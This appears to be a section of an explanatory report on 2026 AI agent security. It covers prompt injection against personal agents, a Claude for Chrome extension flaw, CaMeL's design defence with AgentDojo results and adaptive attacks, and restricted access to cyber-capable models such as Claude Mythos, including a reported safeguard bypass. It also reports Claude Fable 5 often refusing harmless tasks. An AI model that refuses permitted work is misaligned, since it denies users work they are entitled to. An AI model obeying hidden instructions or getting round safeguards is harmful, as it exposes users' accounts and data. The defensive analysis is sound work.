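Research and coding assistants mostly work on a task someone has just given them, while personal agents keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched personal agents called dots in September 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that pursue a user's goals across the apps the user connects.

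Since 2 December, dots have been available to subscribers on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and able to log in to websites with saved passwords, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user has to approve the login. OpenAI says the model does not see passwords stored in the password manager 1Password.

Hiding the password keeps an attacker from stealing it through the model, but does not protect what is in the account. The dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it, so it still has access to the account if it reads a hidden instruction an hour after the user approved the login. OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts, which may catch the attack. The company acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

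CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, within a month and a half. Many of these users may not have connected anything sensitive, or may have stopped using the agent.

At that scale, even very rare failures would add up. If 10 million agents each read 100 emails and web pages a day, and one in 100 million of these items contained an instruction that worked, ten attacks would succeed every day. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would not stay constant, because an attacker who found a working instruction would send it to more people.

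Users can reduce the risk by giving an agent less access, but CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* points out that more access also makes an agent more capable. Letting an agent act without asking also makes it both more capable and riskier. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the user's web browser. Researchers at Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, because Claude's extension did not check that the request came from the user.

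The attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's browser, so this flaw is harder to exploit than one that only requires sending an email. Manifold rated it "high", or "critical" if the user had turned on the "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude could read the data without the user noticing.

### Leaks with other causes

Several problems reported as AI data leaks have little to do with hidden instructions in an email, and a defence against one may do nothing to prevent another.

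A user can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal the instructions its developer gave it. This mainly harms the developer, unless those instructions contain a password or other secret. A model may also repeat passages it memorised during training. That data is in the model itself, so disconnecting the user's accounts or blocking web requests would not protect it.

Staff may also paste secrets into a chatbot. The assistant does what they asked, but the company that runs it now has the secret, and intermediaries may have it too. Security researcher HD Moore tested what happens next. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, each containing a different fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account.

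The team used each secret once, with one provider, and controlled the systems that the secrets appeared to unlock, so it could tell when somebody tried a secret and which provider had received it. Moore concluded that intruders had broken into three providers without the companies knowing. Some resellers, which pass customers' prompts on to AI companies, were keeping copies, and some services ignored privacy settings. The method probably missed other leaks, because it could not detect a thief who copied a secret but never tried it.

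Agents can also be careless with data. In September 2026, researchers reported PixelLeak, in which AI agents had left screenshots containing technology companies' sensitive data where outsiders could see them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*). As with the missing configuration file, the agents did this without an attacker misleading them.

Google's 2026 threat reports also cover attackers who steal credentials for AI services or tamper with the software around a model. These are ordinary intrusions with a new kind of target. A stolen access key lets an attacker use the victim's account directly, and altered software can copy data before the model reads it. Training a model to resist hidden instructions would not stop either attack.

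### Demonstrations and real harm

Published accounts of the four attacks in the table describe what researchers achieved, and none identifies a victim. Cato knows of no one who has used the ReLeak flaws against a customer. Radware says in its press release that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot behind ZombieAgent. But it lists that sentence among its forward-looking statements, which it warns could differ from actual results, so the sentence is not evidence of a real attack.

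However, criminals are developing tools to use hidden instructions against AI agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). They have also had an opportunity in Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had a flaw that could leak users' chats. A researcher told Grok's makers about the flaw in June 2026, but it still worked when journalists reported it in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

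Few victims are known, possibly because real attacks are rare. Researchers usually report a flaw privately and wait for the fix before they publish, which gives attackers less time to copy it. Attackers also have easier methods, such as trying default passwords.

The other possibility is that victims do not notice. In a leak like ShadowLeak, neither the user nor the company would see anything wrong. A ransom demand would reveal the theft, but a spy would have good reason to stay quiet, so the absence of known victims is better evidence against widespread extortion than against espionage.

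The clearest cases of real exposure have had other causes. The coding assistant's passwords worked, the PixelLeak screenshots contained companies' own data, and the intrusions Moore detected were real even though the secrets were fake. A company worried about leaks today has at least as much reason to control what its staff and agents do with passwords as to look for hidden instructions in email.

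As with EchoLeak, the providers hold most of the records that could show whether anyone used these flaws. Once OpenAI or Microsoft knows how an attack works, it can search for earlier requests that fit the pattern, if it still has the records.

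## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Developers can protect an assistant against hidden instructions by making the model better at recognising and ignoring them, either by training it or by filtering what it reads. They can also accept that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and build the software around it so that a deceived model cannot send private data out.

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", takes the second approach. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented it in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen whose developers claimed strong guarantees. He notes that CaMeL builds partly on his own idea, so he is not a neutral judge.

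### How well models resist on their own

Researchers often test both approaches on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an assistant handling email and files, workplace chat, travel bookings and bank payments. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments or paying a bill, and 27 attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 tests. Ordinary code checks whether the assistant completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded, because an attack that deceived the assistant might also deceive a language model used as the judge.

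In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences on AgentDojo using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the last row gives the figures CaMeL's developers published.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 58% |
| Detector that looks for injected instructions | 41% | 8% |
| Second model that removes suspicious text | 74% | 0% |
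| CaMeL | 54% | 0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but halved the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed. The second model, which cleans the output of the assistant's tools, matched CaMeL on security and lost far fewer tasks. These figures alone give little reason to choose CaMeL.

But a filter that stops every attack in a fixed set may still fail against an attacker who studies it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves concluded that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak and that a good benchmark needs attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most published defences.

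Developers have also trained models to resist injections, and they now report how well this works in system cards, which document a model's test results. The results depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

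If those attempts had been independent, at least one of 20 would have succeeded 98% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁰). Evidently, some attacks fail however often the attacker tries, while others succeed quickly. The success rate of a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

Later models do much better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios with a web browser, though the true success rate could be as high as 2.8% at the 95% confidence level. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for Mythos 5, whose result Anthropic had described as the best yet on that test.

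Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without any added defence, resisted all 949 attacks in an extended version of AgentDojo. They warn that this does not show general immunity, because a large public competition had produced successful attacks on every leading model it covered. Resistance can also make a model overcautious. In the same test, Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

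Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% of the time on a newer benchmark with harder attacks and less predictable tasks.

Willison argues that even a 1% failure rate is too high in security. If defences against SQL injection failed that often, he writes, attackers would break in almost at once. OpenAI, like the NCSC, said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

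### A request to send a meeting summary

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the notes from Tuesday's meeting and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, whose address is in the project's contact list. The notes are internal, but the contact list belongs to an outside supplier, and someone there has replaced Julie's address with their own.

CaMeL uses two language models. The first, the planning model, receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but neither document. It turns the request into a short program that opens the notes, gets a summary, opens the contact list, gets Julie's address, and sends the summary to that address. It writes this program before the assistant opens either document, so text in the documents cannot influence the program.

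The second model reads the documents. The program calls it twice, once for the summary and once for the address. A hidden instruction may well mislead this model, but the model has no tools, so it can't send an email or open another file. It can only return a value, and the program can require that value to have a certain form, such as an email address.

The planning model does not receive the result. The program refers to the address by a name, much as a spreadsheet formula refers to a cell, whatever the cell contains.

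An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of label that CaMeL attaches to a value, its sources and its permitted readers. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. A value inherits the labels of whatever the program used to produce it. In the example, the labels might be:

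| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Internal file | Project team, including Julie |
| Summary | Internal file | Project team, including Julie |
| Contact list | Supplier's document | Project team and supplier |
| Address for the email | Supplier's document | Project team and supplier |

Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter runs that tool's rule, a piece of code that checks the labels and allows or denies the action. Here the company's rule might let an email go to any address the employee typed, or to anyone already allowed to read its contents.

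The false address fails on both counts because it came from the supplier's document and its owner is not allowed to read the meeting notes. The interpreter therefore stops the email or asks the employee about it. If the contact list had contained Julie's real address, the email would have gone out without a question, because she is allowed to read the notes.

This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the address as suspicious, or on how cleverly the attacker worded the document. The assistant still meets all three of Willison's conditions for a leak, but the rules limit which data each recipient can receive.

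In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between a planning model and a reading model. CaMeL's developers pointed out that this division would not be enough here. The plan would be exactly what the employee wanted, but the summary would go to the attacker. CaMeL adds a record of where values come from and checks rules against it.

The division may also improve privacy. Extracting an address from a document is easier than writing a program, so a smaller model could do it, perhaps on the employee's own computer. The company that runs the planning model would then never see the documents.

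### What the guarantee covers

The plan and the rules protect against different attacks. The plan prevents anything the assistant reads from adding an action that the planning model did not include, a property called control-flow integrity. If the plan contains branches, such as "if the meeting was cancelled, tell the team", a document can still affect which one the program takes.

This alone stops many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted AgentDojo's 144 banking tests by what the attack requires. In 97 of them, the plan for the user's task would never include the action the attacker needs. For instance, a plan to summarize recent payments has no step that sends money.

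In the other 47 tests, the plan contains an action that the attacker could misuse, as in the meeting example. Here the protection comes from the rules, so it depends on how good they are and on whether the data is labelled correctly. If the company had marked the supplier's contact list as a trusted source, and its rule accepted addresses from trusted sources, the summary would have gone to the attacker.

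CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is genuine. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker could persuade an employee to give the assistant a harmful request. The planning model would then write a harmful plan, and only the rules could block it.

The guarantee covers the assistant's actions but not the accuracy of its answers. A hidden instruction in the meeting notes could still produce a misleading summary, which the assistant would correctly send to Julie. Tallam and Miller add that a summary might pass an attacker's instruction on to a person, who then follows it.

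False data can also affect actions. In tests with GPT-5.2, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that planted false data got past CaMeL's normal rules in 23.1% of attacks but never got past its strict setting.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that steps that each follow the rules can together send data where nobody meant it to go. For example, one rule might let the assistant save a summary in a project folder, and another might let it share that folder with a supplier, who could then read the summary. Data can also leak through indirect signals that CaMeL does not fully control, such as how long a task takes.

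Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks information. CaMeL's developers had not proved that the tracking is sound, and they called a formal treatment a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues built a comparable system with a computer-checked proof covering its tracking, but people still have to label the sources correctly and put checks on the right tools.

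Even if each of a company's agents runs CaMeL, outside text can become a trusted instruction when one agent hands work to another, because the second treats the message as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models and 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent ran it separately. None succeeded once the agents also kept instructions and outside data apart in their messages to each other. The researchers had turned off the rules about data, so these results measure only the protection from the plan.

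### Lost usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended assistant, but the loss in performance may be larger. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, and CaMeL's developers reported 54% for GPT-4o.

CaMeL's rules seem to account for much of the loss in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with its rules off and 18 with them on. With so few tasks, the true completion rate with the rules on could be anywhere from about 11% to 64%. With the rules on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished.

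Some ordinary tasks look just like attacks. When a user asks the assistant to pay a bill saved as a text file, the amount and account number have to come from a document that someone else wrote. A rule against using such values in a payment blocks real bills as well as false ones.

Garby and colleagues tried a compromise in their own agent, Randori, whose planning model can declare, before reading anything, that it will trust a particular document. With the same GPT-5.2 model, Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the assistant to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Tracking could only have prevented this by forbidding the task, because the user had asked the assistant to follow the file.

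CaMeL also fails at some tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary assistant can open a second file if the first one shows that it's needed, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model included that possibility in the plan. A request to deal with whatever is in this morning's email gives the planning model almost nothing to plan from.

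More capable models are better at anticipating what might happen. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The rules were off in this test too, so it does not show whether the rules also cause fewer failures with better models. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, co-wrote the study, so independent confirmation of the trend would be useful.

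Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that the agent never used. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

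It also had weaker protection. A rule about sending email can check the recipient, but the same mouse click might open a menu or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the rules about data, and showed that a misleading screen could still make the agent follow a harmful branch of its own plan.

CaMeL also costs more to run and can be slow. Tallam and Miller point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate that checking ten emails one after another could take more than ten seconds, which might not matter for an overnight report but would annoy a customer waiting for an answer. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and using ordinary software to read documents with a fixed format.

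### Who writes the rules and who approves the exceptions

Somebody has to write rules for what each tool may do with each kind of data. AgentDojo has about 70 tools, while a large company may have hundreds, and its rules have to change whenever its staff, suppliers or software change. Tallam and Miller expect such rules to become inconsistent and hard to audit unless the company manages them centrally. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds this kind of policy hard to think through.

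Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check a plan before the assistant carries out any of it. Suppose a company requires the incident response team's approval before anyone disconnects a machine from the network. If the plan lacks that approval, the software reports this at the start, and the planning model can revise the plan. Ordinary CaMeL would find the problem only when it reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis.

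When a rule blocks a legitimate task, the usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but people who see too many of these requests stop reading them. An employee who gets 20 a day will answer about 4,600 in a working year of 230 days. If one request comes from an attack, the employee would still be right to approve the other 4,599. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that user fatigue is a problem.

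Tallam and Miller propose asking for approval less often. The assistant could read data such as calendar entries after a basic check, and would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files based on untrusted data. Only actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as a bank transfer, would need the full checks and a stronger form of approval. The risk is that someone puts an action in the wrong group. For example, moving a file to a shared folder is in their middle group, although it can expose the file to everyone who uses the folder.

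The action an assistant takes also has to be the one that was approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which an approval covers one exact request, and any later change to the recipient or the content cancels it. The model works with reference numbers and short summaries, while separate software holds the full documents. On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and it completed 61% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70% for an unprotected assistant with the same model. That drop in completed tasks is smaller than most of those found for CaMeL, but SecureClaw's protection was slightly weaker on this benchmark.

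### Limits in commercial products

CaMeL began as a research prototype, but the idea of limiting agents by design has support in industry. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The researchers recommend building agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, and accept that such agents will be less useful.

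Several products already have simpler limits. For example, Salesforce has a list of trusted web addresses, Copilot needs the user's approval to send an email, and OpenAI's dots need the user's approval to log in to a website. Limits like these are much easier to add to an existing product because they do not require a planning model or a record of where each value came from.

A list of trusted addresses is also less precise than CaMeL's labels because it treats all data alike. Once a supplier's website is on the list, the assistant can send it a delivery date or the company's payroll. CaMeL's labels would let a company allow the delivery date but block the payroll.

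## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and the use of the same skills for defence

An AI company can limit who uses a model as well as what the model may do. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, it started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

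The policy works only if three things are true:

- Mythos is well ahead of the models that attackers can use.
- The lead lasts long enough for software makers to fix the flaws it finds.
- Defenders can put the model to work.

### Who got access

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which they could use to search their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

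In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

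Choosing large suppliers lets one fix protect everyone who installs it. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and the about 200 organisations chosen are at most 0.1% of that number.

### From one private model to two versions

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release. A week later, it released a public version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards passed questions on some subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

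Later that month, the US government used export controls to suspend access to both models after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Both returned around 1 July, though Mythos 5 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks the bypass technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it gives little indication of how well the filter would block new ones.

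In August, Anthropic began to offer the model's results more widely than the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a suggested fix or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, and invited security companies to build the model into their own products.

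Since 6 October, security staff have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
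| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove who they are with an identity document. Organisations applying for Red Team access must show evidence of earlier security work and confirm that they do background checks. The US government helps review applications for Specialized access, the level to which Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members. Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things, at all three levels, and it normally keeps records of what users do to look for misuse.

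Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, keeps the same division. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but only approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 68% less than Mythos Preview. In seven months, Anthropic had gone from restricting the model itself to restricting only the version with fewer safeguards.

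### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began vetting security users in February 2026, two months before Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept its strongest released model available to the public, with safeguards, and reduced refusals for approved users.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in place by May. The public had GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards. Verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be more capable.

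In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters around it, and Daybreak Red gives them the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the public version responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work (such as developing exploits), the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model's own training still made it refuse.

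OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's policy as its own models improved. In August it delayed GPT-6 Astra after concluding that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI released Astra broadly in September but held back some of these capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the specialised version on 5 November, which went first to selected Daybreak Red customers.

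Anthropic and OpenAI now each sell a safeguarded model to the public and a less restricted one to approved users. Both also subsidise defenders. Anthropic has added a $35 million fund for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits. These credits help defenders pay for the models but also bring the companies new customers.

### What Mythos found and how much got fixed

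Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software within about a month. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the example of the internet company Cloudflare, which found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. The report does not say how many of the 10,000 the partners fixed.

There are better records for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Some of the flaws were very old, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for everything that Mythos and its other Claude models have found. On 2 November they were:

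| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by these companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them (629 of 5,087), and under 2% of everything the models had flagged. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some may be mistaken and need no fix. Anthropic also misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. But outside companies had confirmed about 4,100 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported. Some of these were already known, and others had not been written up for lack of time.

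The backlog of unfixed findings is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 findings and 421 fixes almost five months after the launch. About two months later, Anthropic's totals were higher by 11,813 findings and 208 fixes, or about 57 new findings for every new fix.

Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes, while its detailed list contained only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings are real, and mentions the widely used program curl, where only one of five reported findings proved to be a vulnerability.

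This disagreement is partly about definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as real if an outside company can reproduce the flaw, even if the maintainer already knew of it or sees no need to fix it. Five findings in one program are also too few to challenge a rate based on thousands. The severity ratings are the more serious problem, since overworked maintainers use them to decide what to fix first.

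In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its results while withholding the details. Anthropic replies that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would put them at risk. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it posts a code computed from the details, so anyone can later check that the details have not changed. The code shows that the finding existed, but not that it was serious.

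### How far ahead Mythos was

The best evidence of a lead comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model two months earlier. The searches covered different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have put more effort into one than the other, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by those differences alone.

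Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's spring tests suggest that Mythos was better than most, though one competitor was close. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Glasswing began, and the model completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. From then on, OpenAI's safeguards were the main thing keeping similar skills from attackers.

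Other companies also caught up sooner than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic predicted that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra about three months later, and Astra has since solved a harder cyber range than the one Mythos passed in April.

The lead over attackers was probably longer than that over competitors, because most attackers have not been using the best models. The intrusions reported in autumn 2026 relied largely on cheap models and known weaknesses. This supports restricting Mythos, but also means that much of the immediate danger came from flaws that defenders could have fixed without Mythos.

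The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. The report is unconfirmed, but some 200 organisations and their suppliers are involved, and a security failure at any one of them could let outsiders use the model.

### How long the lead lasts

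Open-weight models limit any lead, because nobody can vet the people who download them or restore safeguards that users remove. AISI measured how far these models trail by matching each one to the closed model that performed most like it and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a lag of four months. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

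AISI's July figure of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model.

If the lag is counted from 7 April, attackers would have an unrestricted model as good as Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026 by AISI's estimate, and between early October and early November by Epoch AI's. AISI warned that the lag it had measured might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Even so, Kimi K3, now an open-weight model, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in July. The first Mythos version completed it three times in ten, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to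 chance.

By any of these estimates, the head start was too short for open-source software. By early November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, and 4,458 remained. Between Garrity's count and the November total, they fixed about 100 a month. At that rate, fixing the rest would take more than three and a half years, not counting any flaws Anthropic reports in the meantime.

Anthropic's May report gives an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, but that average leaves out flaws that are still unfixed. At the time of the report, maintainers had fixed only 75 of 530 serious flaws. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

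Companies that own their code can fix it faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product used a public model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' dependence on volunteers and on a careful disclosure process. The head start therefore helped a company like Mozilla more than it helped a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of others use.

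A fix protects people only once they install it, and more fixes give software like exploit_agent more to work from. Installing updates in a hurry can also cause problems. In November, the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press.

### Whether finding flaws favours the defender

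Anthropic hopes that AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage, because developers can search their code for flaws before they release it. The outcome depends on how many of those flaws they fix and whether attackers' models find different ones.

Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws and a model finds 80% of them. If the developer searches first and fixes all 40 flaws it finds, 10 remain, and an attacker searching independently with an equally good model would find 8. If the developer fixes only 5 of the 40, 45 remain and the attacker would find 36. The developer's search helps far less in the second case, though it finds just as many flaws, because most of them are left unfixed.

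The attacker would find fewer than 8 if the two models tend to find the same flaws. Some findings do overlap, since Garrity counted 18 that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. However, new models also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so a browser that one model has searched is evidently still vulnerable to attackers with a later one. In November, months after Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, though some may have been in newer code.

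Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, and models are getting better at the rest. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 Linux vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders use exploits to prove that a flaw matters and that a fix works, but exploits are at least as useful to attackers.

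### AISI's search of its own systems

To test what defenders can do with these skills, AISI used several models for two weeks to look for weaknesses in a separate copy of its own cloud platform that had the same defences but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a hypothetical attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or credentials.

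The teams tried three methods. A model read the platform's source code and reported problems, an agent explored the running system by itself, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action.

Reading the code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of these reports overstated the severity or described flaws that could not be exploited, and some described deliberate design choices. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time in the end. Anthropic's open-source work has the same bottleneck on a larger scale.

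The other two methods found an unusual configuration mistake that let an ordinary user reach other users' work in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found this attack path for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

Staff time would have cost far more than the tokens. For example, five specialists for two weeks at £400 a day each would cost £20,000. A small company without such specialists could buy the tokens but might not know what to do with the results.

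AISI found and fixed several real problems, which is good evidence that the skills help a capable defender. When it also tested its alarms, a basic commercial alerting system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts. An intruder with the same initial access could have found the path just as cheaply, but would have had to work on the live system and risk setting off the more advanced alarm.

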